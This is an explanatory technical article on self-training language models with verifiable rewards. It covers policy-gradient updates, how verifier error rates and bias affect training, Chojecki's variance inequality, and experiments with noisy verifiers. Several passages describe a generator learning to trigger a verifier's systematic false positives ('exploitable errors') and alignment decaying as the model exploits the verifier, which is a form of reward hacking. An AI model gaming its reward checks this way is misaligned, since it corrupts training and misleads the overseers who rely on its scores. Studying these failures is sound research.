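# Improving the verifier rather than the generator in self-training language models

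## How a model trains on its own checked output

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. Most of its training consists of predicting text that people wrote. Self-training adds a later stage in which the model learns from its own output. The model answers many questions, a scorer rates the answers, and a training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When the scorer is a program that compares the answer with a known result or runs the submitted code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

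The loop has three parts, which Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, calls the generator, verifier and updater. The generator, or policy, is the model itself, which produces candidate answers. The verifier scores each candidate and can be a program, another model, or the same model with a different prompt. The updater changes the model's parameters based on the scores, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

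### One question through the loop

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loop with a school arithmetic question about how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at 12 dollars an hour. The right answer is 10 dollars. The generator samples five answers, and a language model acting as judge marks each one correct (score 1) or incorrect (score 0).

| Answer | Working | Result in dollars | Right? | Score |
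|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/60 = 0.833 hours, times 12 | 10 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 5/6 of an hour, times 12 | 10 | yes | 1 |
| 3 | 50 minutes taken as 0.5 hours, times 12 | 6 | no | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 dollars a minute, times 50 | 10 | yes | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 hours, times 12, plus a bonus of 2 | 8 | no | 1 |

The judge is wrong twice. It rejects answer 4, which is right, and accepts answer 5, which contains an invented bonus.

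The simplest update discards the rejected answers and trains on the rest as ordinary text, adjusting the parameters to raise the summed log-probability of answers 1, 2 and 5. Practitioners call this rejection sampling fine-tuning. Three of the five sampled answers were correct (60%), as are two of the three accepted answers (66.7%), so the model trains on a slightly higher share of correct answers than it produced. It also trains on the invented bonus, with the same weight as on the correct solutions.

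The other common update is a policy gradient. It estimates the direction in which to move the parameters by

ĝ = (1/N) · Σᵢ rᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the question, N is the number of sampled answers (five), yᵢ is the i-th answer, and rᵢ is the verifier's score for it. π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to that answer. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that most rapidly increases the quantity written after it. Each answer therefore contributes a change that would make it more likely, scaled by its score. The updater then changes the parameters to θ + ηĝ, where η is a small step size. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single score for the whole answer reinforces every token in it, including those in faulty steps.

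OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of introductory material on reinforcement learning, derives the formula in full. Training aims to raise the expected score, Σ π(y | x) · r(y), summed over all possible answers y. The gradient of this score is Σ ∇π(y | x) · r(y). Because ∇ log π = ∇π/π, we can replace ∇π with π · ∇ log π, which turns the sum into an average of r · ∇ log π over answers drawn from the model. A finite sample of answers then gives an estimate of that average.

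With scores of 0 and 1, the first policy-gradient step points in the same direction as fine-tuning on the accepted answers, since rejected answers contribute nothing. The two methods differ once the updater subtracts a baseline from each answer's score to get its advantage. In the example, using the mean score of 0.6 as the baseline gives each accepted answer an advantage of +0.4 and each rejected one −0.6. The update then pushes the probability of answers 3 and 4 down and that of the others up. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind many recent reasoning models, computes advantages in roughly this way, by comparing answers to the same question.

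*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of updating a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using questions with known answers. The model's average accuracy over three benchmarks started at 23.6%. Fine-tuning on accepted answers raised it to 52.3%, or to 56.1% with a correction for answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model and a cap on the size of the changes. GRPO reached 56.3%. Training on accepted answers alone was faster at first, but the model's answers lost variety and GRPO overtook it. The choice among these updates changed the result by at most four points, out of a gain of about thirty, so the generator and the verifier look more promising to improve.

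### Why a uniform score teaches nothing

If the verifier gives every answer the same score c, the expected update is c · Σ π · ∇ log π = c · Σ ∇π = c · ∇(Σ π). This is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

A model with a single parameter θ shows the cancellation. Suppose it gives a right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and p is currently 0.6. The gradient of log p is 1 − p = 0.4, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p = −0.6. Right answers, which occur 60% of the time, therefore push θ up by 0.4, and wrong answers, which occur 40% of the time, push it down by 0.6. If all answers get the same score, the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. A perfect verifier scores wrong answers 0, which removes the second term and leaves an average push of +0.24.

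Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, states the general result as a corollary: without a verifier that discriminates between answers, the loop yields no systematic gain. This result holds on average. Any one batch may contain more right or wrong answers than usual, and an update without a baseline will follow that chance variation. Song and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained on their own unverified output got worse.

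### What can serve as a verifier

An answer checker extracts the final result and compares it with a reference answer. The math checker in *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, normalizes the result and uses the algebra library SymPy to decide whether it equals the reference, returning 1 or 0. For code, the same project runs test cases. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that a correct program must pass such tests, but passing them doesn't prove a program correct, because it can still fail on an untested input.

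A proof checker avoids that problem by certifying that a program meets its specification on every input, or that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the last. This requires more work from the generator, which must now supply the proof along with the code, including annotations such as loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats). *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) identifies these annotations as the practical bottleneck.

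A judge model can score responses that no program can check. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. The judge marks whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted sum of these verdicts. Finally, a majority vote over the model's own answers can replace an answer key. In the babysitting example, three of the five answers are 10 dollars, so a vote would accept those three and reject the other two, which is correct in all five cases. If the model had mistaken 50 minutes for half an hour in most of its answers, the vote would have accepted the wrong answer.

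Real training runs mix different kinds of verifier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a recent open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based verifiers for science questions, and a rubric judge for research reports.

### How a verifier goes wrong

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, such as answer 5 in the table. A false negative is a right answer that it rejects, such as answer 4. An answer checker that compares text character by character produces a false negative when it rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi also cite false positives in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. If the aim is valid reasoning, an accepted answer with the correct number but faulty steps is also a false positive.

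The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge in the example accepted one of two wrong answers and rejected one of three right answers, so its FPR is 1/2 and its FNR is 1/3. Youden's index, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, combines the two rates. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. For this judge it is 1/6. In the toy case, a verifier with these error rates reduces the average push from 0.24 to 0.24 × 1/6 = 0.04, which is still in the right direction.

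That calculation assumes the errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing in the answer except whether it is correct. Repetition reduces the effect of variance, a measurement's scatter around its own average, but not of bias, the distance between that average and the truth. If a judge accepts wrong answers 30% of the time, independently at each call, a majority of nine calls accepts them only about 10% of the time. But a judge that accepts any answer mentioning a bonus will accept answer 5 on all nine calls. The update also makes mentions of a bonus more likely, so the next round contains more of them, and the judge accepts those as well. A systematic false positive of this kind, which the generator can learn to trigger, is an exploitable error.

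Some of the variation among a model's answers comes from how they are sampled. A language model computes a number xⱼ for each possible next token and picks token j with probability proportional to exp(xⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have numbers 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the first approaches 100%. A generator at zero temperature would return the same answer five times, leaving the verifier nothing to choose between. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. A judge model also has a temperature, but its outputs don't need to vary.

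### The generation–verification gap

Song and colleagues measure what a verifier adds by the generation–verification gap: the model's accuracy after re-weighting its answers by the verifier's scores, minus its accuracy before. In the example the gap is 66.7 − 60 = 6.7 percentage points. For a verifier that simply accepts or rejects, a little algebra gives the gap on a single question as

gap = a(1 − a) · J / q

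where a is the share of sampled answers that are right and q the share that the verifier accepts. With a = 0.6, J = 1/6 and q = 0.6 this returns the same 6.7 points. The gap vanishes if the generator is always right or always wrong, and it vanishes if J is zero, however good the generator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same difference under the name verifier gain, and found that it predicts the improvement from resampling until the verifier accepts.

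A model can have a positive gap on its own answers only if it judges them better than chance. The usual reason to expect this is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the standard example of factoring the product of two 1000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them takes a split second. Similarly, solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a filled grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. For reasoning in general, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that a generator has to discover a whole chain of deductions, whereas a verifier only has to test the chain it is given.

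Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also observes that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do much the same for code. Even when a problem's solution is easier to check than to find, a model may not be able to check it reliably. When Song and colleagues gave language models 4-by-4 Sudokus, only the largest models, at around 70 billion parameters, improved by checking their own solutions, while the smaller ones could not check solutions reliably.

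Facts are a difficult case for self-checking. A model that has never encountered the capital of some country can't derive it, and it needs the same missing knowledge to judge whether a proposed city is the capital. Song and colleagues found generation-verification gaps below one percentage point on trivia questions at every model size they tried. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates this. The researchers taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. With too little exposure, the models could neither state a fact nor confirm it. With more, they could confirm it before they could state it, and with enough, they could usually do both. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but also kept confirming the old one, which can easily produce false positives.

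The two results are probably compatible. Davidson and colleagues asked models to accept a true statement and reject a false one, both supplied by someone else. Song and colleagues filtered the models' own outputs, so a right answer could be kept only if the model had generated it.

### A better generator or a better verifier

The loop can be improved through either factor of the product a(1 − a) · J. One way is to improve the generator by starting from a stronger model or sampling more answers with greater variety, so that even hard questions yield some right answers to reinforce. The other is to make the verifier separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly and consistently. Chojecki advises anyone whose training has stalled to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator". This advice rests on the variance inequality, which limits how much noise an update can carry and still be expected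 to help. Methods for strengthening the verifier include combining several judges, running code or checking proofs, scoring answers relative to their group, judging at a lower temperature than is used for generation, and training the verifier itself.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* disputes in its title that the verifier is the bottleneck. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate, which would mean that some improvements in reliability help a lot and others hardly at all. The questions are therefore when a more reliable check helps a self-training model more than a better generator would, and which of these methods remove errors that the model can learn to exploit rather than random errors that would average out with more samples.

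## The variance inequality and the case for improving the verifier first

Chojecki derives the advice to strengthen the verifier from an estimate of how much one noisy update improves a model on average. Let F(θ) be the model's true performance with parameters θ, for example its score on a fixed set of tests. Its gradient, written g*, is the update that training would ideally follow. The training loop has no access to g*, only to the update ĝ that it computes from sampled answers and their scores. Chojecki splits this update into four parts:

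ĝ = ρ · g* + ξ_G + ξ_V + b

- ρ · g* is the useful part. The alignment coefficient ρ is 1 if the average update equals the true gradient, 0 if it has no component along it, and negative if it points the wrong way.
- ξ_G is generator noise, which comes from the chance selection of questions and answers in a batch. It remains even with a perfect verifier, because another five answers to the babysitting question might include four right ones, or only two.
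- ξ_V is verifier noise, which comes from random error in the scores.
- b is bias, a push in some other direction that recurs in every batch. A judge that always accepts invented bonuses produces one.

Both noise vectors average to zero over many batches. Their variances, σ_G² and σ_V², are their average squared lengths. The derivation assumes that the noises are uncorrelated and that b is small enough to ignore.

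### The largest safe step

For a small step size η, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in performance from θ to θ + ηĝ:

ΔF ≈ η · ⟨g*, ĝ⟩ + (η²/2) · ĝᵀHĝ

The inner product ⟨g*, ĝ⟩ measures how far the update points along the true gradient. H, the matrix of second derivatives of F, describes how the slope changes as the parameters move. L is an upper limit on this curvature in any direction. In the worst case, performance curves downward at the rate L along the whole update, and the second term equals −(η²L/2)‖ĝ‖².

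Now average over many possible batches. In the first term the noises cancel, since they point along g* as often as against it, and ηρ‖g*‖² remains. In the second term they don't cancel, because squared lengths are never negative. This gives

E[ΔF] ≥ ηρ‖g*‖² − (η²L/2) · (ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

up to terms of higher order in η. The variance inequality is the condition that the right-hand side is positive:

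ρ‖g*‖² > (ηL/2) · (ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

The benefit of a step grows in proportion to η and the penalty in proportion to η², so large steps are the dangerous ones. Solving for η gives the largest safe step:

η_max = 2ρ‖g*‖² / [L · (ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)]

The best step is half as large, and it guarantees an average gain of ρ²‖g*‖⁴ / [2L · (ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)].

Suppose ‖g*‖² = 1, ρ = 1, L = 1 and both noise variances are 4. Averaging the scores of four independent judges reduces the verifier variance to 1. Using four times as many independently sampled answers per batch reduces both variances to 1.

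| Setting | σ_G² | σ_V² | Largest safe step | Best guaranteed gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 4 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.056 |
| Four independent judges | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| Perfect oracle | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| One judge, fourfold batch | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.167 |

### The hallucination barrier

Chojecki applies the inequality to a model that judges its own answers by simply asking itself whether they are correct. The derivation takes ρ to be about 1 and the verifier noise to be about as large as the generator noise. Write SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) for ‖g*‖² divided by either variance, which is 1/4 in the first row of the table. The condition then becomes

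1 > (ηL/2) · (1 + 2/SNR)

Chojecki argues that realistic step sizes rarely satisfy this condition when the SNR is modest, so training stalls or wanders at random. Chojecki calls this the hallucination barrier and proposes that it explains why naive self-correction fails.

The proposed way past the barrier is to make the verifier less noisy than the generator. Chojecki expects combining judges, using group-relative scores and judging at a low temperature to achieve this. Running code or checking proofs removes almost all the noise. Chojecki explains AlphaZero's success the same way, since it learned Go by playing itself and the rules of the game determined who won.

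### The two noises enter the inequality in the same way

The condition depends on the two variances only through their sum, σ_G² + σ_V², so it does not favour the verifier. Reducing either variance by the same amount has the same effect. In the example, a perfect oracle helps exactly as much as doubling the batch, since both lower the sum from 8 to 4.

Chojecki's corollary "Verifier SNR dominance" states that for any generator noise and any sufficiently small step, a good enough verifier makes the expected gain positive. At a step of 0.3, for instance, the noises must sum to less than 5.67, which three independent judges achieve. But the same algebra works with the generator and verifier swapped. At a step of 0.5, the sum must be below 3 and the generator noise alone is 4, so no improvement to the verifier can satisfy the condition, while the fourfold batch does.

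Chojecki acknowledges the symmetry. The case for the verifier rests on a further, practical claim that verifier noise is usually easier to reduce because a generator's output is inherently varied. Whether that is true depends on how much compute judging takes. Four judges give the same gain in the example as a batch 1.6 times as large. Suppose that judging an answer takes c times as much compute as producing it and training on it. Using four judges takes 1 + 4c units of compute per answer in the original batch, and using the larger batch takes 1.6 · (1 + c). The judges take less compute only if c is below 1/4. A one-word verdict on a long solution probably meets that condition, but a judge that writes a long chain of reasoning may not.

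Generator noise can also be reduced with little extra compute. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) notes that a single reward may have to cover thousands of tokens, which makes updates noisy even when a verifier only marks answers right or wrong. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the answer. In the previous section's one-parameter model, a perfect verifier gives right answers a push of 0.4 and wrong ones none. With a baseline of 0.4, a right answer gives a push of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and a wrong one −0.4 × −0.6 = 0.24. The average is 0.24 with or without the baseline, but the baseline removes the generator noise by making every push the same. A single baseline value won't cancel the noise completely in a model with billions of parameters.

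Spreading the same number of answers over more questions also reduces gradient variance. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares batches with one answer to each of B questions to batches with eight answers to each of B/8 questions. The eight-answer batches had consistently higher gradient variance, and the difference was larger when the questions came from several domains.

A better generator can also change the true gradient, which the worked example holds fixed. In the one-parameter model this gradient is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. It is 0.24 at p = 0.6 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so when p is that low, a stronger generator would help more than a perfect verifier.

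### Noise slows training but does not stop it

If ρ is positive and there is no bias, η_max is positive too, however noisy the verifier. Chojecki states this as a corollary, but it fits poorly with the word "barrier", since noise under these conditions slows improvement without preventing it. If the SNR in the example were 1/100 instead of 1/4, the largest safe step would fall from 0.22 to about 0.01, and the best guaranteed gain from 0.056 to 0.0025. Training would then need about 22 times as many steps for the same progress, which may be too slow to be worthwhile.

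The inequality is also only a sufficient condition, so violating it doesn't show that a step will do harm. L describes the worst curvature in any direction, and most of the noise may point in directions where performance is nearly flat. Chojecki's *The Geometry of Benchmarks* gives a less pessimistic version that weights the noise in each direction by the curvature there. Neither paper estimates the curvature or the noise of an actual language model, so the claim that realistic step sizes violate the inequality has no numerical support.

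Averaging more judges raises the safe step, but each added judge helps less than the last. With M independent judges, the verifier variance falls to 1/M of its original value, but the generator noise stays the same. The safe step rises from 0.22 with one judge to 0.33 with four and 0.38 with sixteen, against a limit of 0.40 with a perfect oracle. Chojecki claims in a theorem on averaging judges that the safe step grows linearly with their number, all else being equal. That would give 0.89 with four judges, more than twice the limit. Growth is close to linear only while verifier noise far exceeds both the signal and the generator noise, and adding judges that share mistakes helps even less.

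Ordinary training, which has no verifier, involves the same kind of calculation. McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 to choose batch sizes by comparing the variance of the gradient with its size, as *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) recounts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses a second-order expansion to show that the best step first grows in proportion to the batch and then levels off. It also reports that a popular simplified estimate of the noise can understate the directly measured useful batch size by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to use the variance inequality to predict the direction of an effect and to distrust any precise threshold calculated from it.

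### What changes when verifier errors have a direction

Verifier errors also affect ρ, and this effect matters more than the noise. If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and its errors are random, right answers score J higher than wrong ones on average. The average update is then J · g*, as in the toy case of the previous section, so ρ = J.

Chojecki's theorem on averaging judges assumes that a judge's errors average to zero on every answer. A fallible yes-or-no judge can't satisfy that assumption, since an error on a right answer can only lower that answer's score. Averaging the verdicts of four such judges reduces the variance but leaves ρ at J. A majority vote can raise J if the judges are better than chance and err independently.

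The best guaranteed gain depends on ρ², so a loss of alignment reduces it sharply. With ρ = 0.5 and the original noise, the gain in the example is 0.015. Removing all the verifier noise without changing ρ raises the gain to 0.029, while raising ρ to 1 without reducing the noise raises it to 0.056. A verifier that separates right from wrong answers more accurately enlarges the signal, which is a better mathematical reason for improving the verifier than the one in the paper.

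Systematic errors are worse, and they are what the neglected term b represents. Restoring it gives

E[ΔF] ≥ η · (ρ‖g*‖² + ⟨g*, b⟩) − (η²L/2) · (‖ρg* + b‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

Suppose the bias opposes the true gradient, with ⟨g*, b⟩ = −1.5. If ρ and ‖g*‖² are still 1, the first term becomes −0.5η, so every sufficiently small step lowers performance on average. A larger batch, or more judges with the same bias, reduces the noise but not the bias, so performance still falls, with less variation from step to step.

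A bias can also be perpendicular to the true gradient. For example, a judge might score long answers higher on questions where length is unrelated to correctness. If such a bias has a squared length of 4, the best guaranteed gain in the example falls from 0.056 to 0.038. Removing both noises would then raise the gain only to 0.10, compared with 0.50 without the bias. Because the bias is the same in every batch, the model also keeps drifting towards longer answers, possibly to the point where length starts to hurt.

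This weakens the diagnosis behind the hallucination barrier. The barrier depends on the assumption that a self-judging model has ρ close to 1 and that noise is its main problem. Elsewhere in the paper, Chojecki writes that a verifier sharing the generator's parameters inherits its blind spots. A model that treats half an hour as 50 minutes when solving a problem may well make the same mistake when checking the solution. In that case ρ is below 1 or b is large, and making the verdicts less noisy doesn't remove the mistake.

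*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies a model that retrains on its own samples after a verifier has filtered them. Filtering removes inconsistent samples, which lowers the variance of the new estimate, but it also biases the estimate towards the kinds of samples the verifier accepts. One round of retraining helps exactly when the reduction in variance is larger than the error from the added bias.

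Making a verifier deterministic removes noise from its scores but not necessarily bias. In *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (2025), Chojecki proves that the score of a given formal proof has zero variance, because the checker always returns the same verdict. This leaves the variation among the proofs that the generator produces, and any mismatch between the scores used in training and the true ones. The zero-variance result depends only on determinism, so it would also hold for a program that accepts every answer containing the word "bonus". Proof checkers are valuable because their verdicts are also correct.

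### How alignment decays during training

The value of ρ can change as the model learns. Chojecki describes a model that comes to exploit the difference between the verifier's scores and true performance, and represents this by the rule

dρ/dt ≈ −γ · ‖dθ/dt‖

where γ is a positive constant. Alignment falls in proportion to how fast the parameters move. A model that starts at ρ = 1 can therefore travel a total distance of 1/γ through parameter space before ρ reaches zero, whatever its step size.

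The guarantee of improvement runs out earlier, at approximately

ρ_crit ≈ ηL · (σ_G² + σ_V²) / (2‖g*‖²)

With the numbers from the example and a step of 0.1, the threshold is 0.4. A noise-free verifier lowers it to 0.2, and so does halving the step. Neither change keeps ρ itself from falling. To prevent that, Chojecki recommends periodically refreshing the verifier with new human data, stronger teacher models or richer checks. The paper presents the rule as a heuristic and doesn't estimate γ, so it can't be used to work out how often to refresh the verifier.

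Alignment can also fall without any exploitation. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that the signal in such a loop depends only on the verifier's verdicts, not on the truth, so training removes the errors that the verifier can detect and retains the others. If 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and a verifier catches 30 of the wrong ones and accepts every right one, its false positive rate is 1/4 and J is 0.75. If training then eliminates all 30 detectable errors, the verifier accepts the 10 that remain, and J falls to zero. The model has improved a great deal and the verifier hasn't changed, but its verdicts no longer separate right answers from wrong ones and so provide no further training signal.

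### Evidence and related theory

Chojecki's papers contain no experiments, and *The Geometry of Benchmarks* states that the study generated and analysed no data. Chojecki proposes measuring self-improvement as the change in test score per unit of computing power, but that would not show whether noise, bias or a vanishing gradient had limited the improvement. Researchers could test this more directly by scoring the same answers repeatedly to estimate verifier noise, and scoring fresh batches with a trusted checker to estimate generator noise.

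There is indirect evidence that gains can shrink for reasons other than random verifier error, although Chojecki writes that the inequality explains "exactly why your RL training plateaus". *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained for two rounds on its own verified output and tested on how often at least one of eight answers passed. Averaged over four training runs, the improvement fell from 7.2 in the first round to 1.9 in the second on an easier set of problems, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on a harder set. Random verifier error is an unlikely cause because the check was automatic. One possible explanation is that the true gradient shrinks as the model comes to answer more of the questions reliably.

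*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) gives more support to improving the verifier. It held the training method fixed, changed only the filter on self-generated code, and attributed the difference in results to the filter's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. But the safety margin can be narrower than the inequality suggests. When a model also invents its own training problems, wrong verdicts affect which problems it sees next, and *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that such training collapsed while J was still above zero.

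Another theoretical argument for improving the verifier doesn't depend on variance. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) leave the generator's parameters unchanged and train only a verifier, which checks a solution step by step. They assume that on a certain share of problems, the generator has a probability of at least α of producing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. With α = 0.5 and ten steps, an unaided generator may get the whole solution right only about once in a thousand attempts.

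The procedure samples a next step from the generator, keeps it if the verifier accepts it, and otherwise samples again. If the verifier rejects every candidate for a step, the system outputs "I don't know". In this example, 14 tries per step are enough to keep the chance of running out of tries below 1%. With a perfect verifier, the system then completes a correct solution more than 99% of the time, using the same weak generator.

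In their theorem, the probability of a false acceptance limits how often the system returns a wrong solution, whereas a false rejection mostly leads to another try or an "I don't know". Suppose the verifier in the ten-step example errs independently at each call. If it rejects 10% of correct steps and never accepts a wrong one, the system gives up on roughly 0.2% of problems. If it accepts 10% of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, about 61% of the finished solutions contain an error. Both verifiers have a J of 0.9, so the average policy-gradient update would be the same size with either.

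However, avoiding false positives entirely can lead a verifier to reject many correct steps. Balcan and colleagues consider a case in which exactly one of n possible steps is faulty and the verifier must learn which. A verifier that must never accept the faulty step may have to reject all n − 1 correct ones before it identifies the faulty one. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept every step until it learns that one was faulty, making only that one mistake.

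These results support improving the verifier for a fixed generator, but only under certain conditions. The generator must sometimes produce the right next step, because the verifier can only select from what the generator produces. The theorem also assumes that the set of verifiers under consideration contains a perfect one, and that a trusted source, such as a human expert, labels steps during training. A model that relies only on its own judgement does not meet this last assumption.

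Balcan and colleagues also show that a verifier can be less reliable if it trains only on exchanges between the generator and a perfect verifier. Once deployed, it will at some point reject a correct step, and the generator may respond with a kind of error that never occurred in those exchanges. They construct a case where this makes wrong acceptances more frequent by a factor that grows with the complexity of the set of verifiers, unless the verifier rejects a constant share of correct steps. Training on the exchanges that the verifier's own verdicts produce avoids the problem, because the trusted source then labels the new errors as they appear.

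## Which verifier errors slow training and which ruin it

A verifier's mistakes reach the generator only through the scores that enter the update. Write r* for the score a perfect verifier would give an answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and r for the score the actual verifier gives. If the errors are random, a wrong answer still scores 1 with probability FPR, and a right answer scores 1 with probability 1 − FNR. One formula covers both cases:

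E[r | r*] = FPR + J · r*

Suppose FPR is 0.1 and FNR is 0.2, so J is 0.7. Wrong answers then score 0.1 on average and right answers 0.8. If the model answers correctly 60% of the time, the mean score is 0.52. Subtracting that as a baseline gives right answers an average advantage of +0.28 and wrong ones −0.42. A perfect verifier would give +0.4 and −0.6, so the errors shrink both advantages to 0.7 of their correct size without changing their signs. The false positives also add 0.1 to every answer's average score, but subtracting the baseline removes this constant.

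### Learning, drift and anti-learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this calculation from one update to a whole training run. They follow p, the probability that the generator answers a question wrongly, under GRPO, which also divides each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the scores. In the simplest version of their model, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

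Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, the model learns and p falls towards 0. If J is zero, right and wrong answers get the same average score, and the model drifts without improving. If J is below zero, wrong answers score higher on average than right ones and training drives p towards 1, which the paper calls anti-learning.

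As long as J is positive, noise affects the speed of training but not its final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Their equations imply a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as 1/t², but with any false negatives it shrinks only as 1/t. When nearly all answers are right, a perfect verifier's scores hardly vary, and dividing by a small σ magnifies the few differences that remain. False negatives keep the scores varying, so this magnification disappears.

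To test the prediction, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They took the true verdicts from unit tests and flipped them at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The table gives the model's accuracy on its first attempt at 594 held-out problems.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
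| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The directions match the theory. However, none of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would all reach the same final accuracy. Many training runs also include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, a smaller J means a lower final accuracy even in theory, because training settles where the effect of the scores balances the penalty.

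The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say their late-training rates support this, but those rates favour a verifier with only false positives. The equation does give the right order at the start of training. If the model solves each problem 12.8% of the time, a verifier with only false negatives rewards few answers, all of them right, and σ is 0.19. A verifier with only false positives rewards most answers, of which only 17% are right, and σ is 0.44. Because the equation divides by σ, learning is about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. That figure assumes very large groups of answers, and for the groups of eight in the experiment the same calculation gives about 1.25.

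### How much random error a model tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied how verifier errors cluster as well as how often they occur. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, scoring each solution by the share of tests it passed. Each problem's test results form a grid, with a row for each solution in the group and a column for each test. They flipped single cells, whole rows, whole columns or the entire grid, and drew new flips each time a problem came up. The best scores on 90 held-out problems at a flip rate of 10% were as follows:

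| What each flip reverses | Best score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 4 |
| One test for every solution | 0.893 | 2 |
| The entire grid | 0.891 | 6 |
| Every test for one solution | 0.864 | 2 |
| One test for one solution | 0.854 | 2 |

Reversing all the scores in a group does little damage because it reverses every advantage in that group. At a flip rate of f, the average advantage is its clean value multiplied by 1 − 2f, which equals J. Flipping scores individually has the same effect on average scores, but it creates differences within groups that should have none. If all eight solutions in a group are right and a flip changes one score to 0, that solution gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get +0.4. Reversing the whole group would have left all eight scores equal and caused no update. With so few runs, the size of the gap between the two kinds of flip is uncertain.

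When Plesner and colleagues increased the rate of whole-grid flips, scores late in training stayed within one point of the clean run's 0.890 up to 20%. They were two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40% and above. The confidence intervals are wider than most of these differences. At 20%, the interval runs from 2.9 points worse than the clean run to 1.8 points better, so the data are consistent with either a moderate loss or no loss. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, with a single run per condition, the best scores were 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% flips.

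They also replaced the unit tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The judges differed in both the rate and the pattern of their errors, and each was used to train only one model, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

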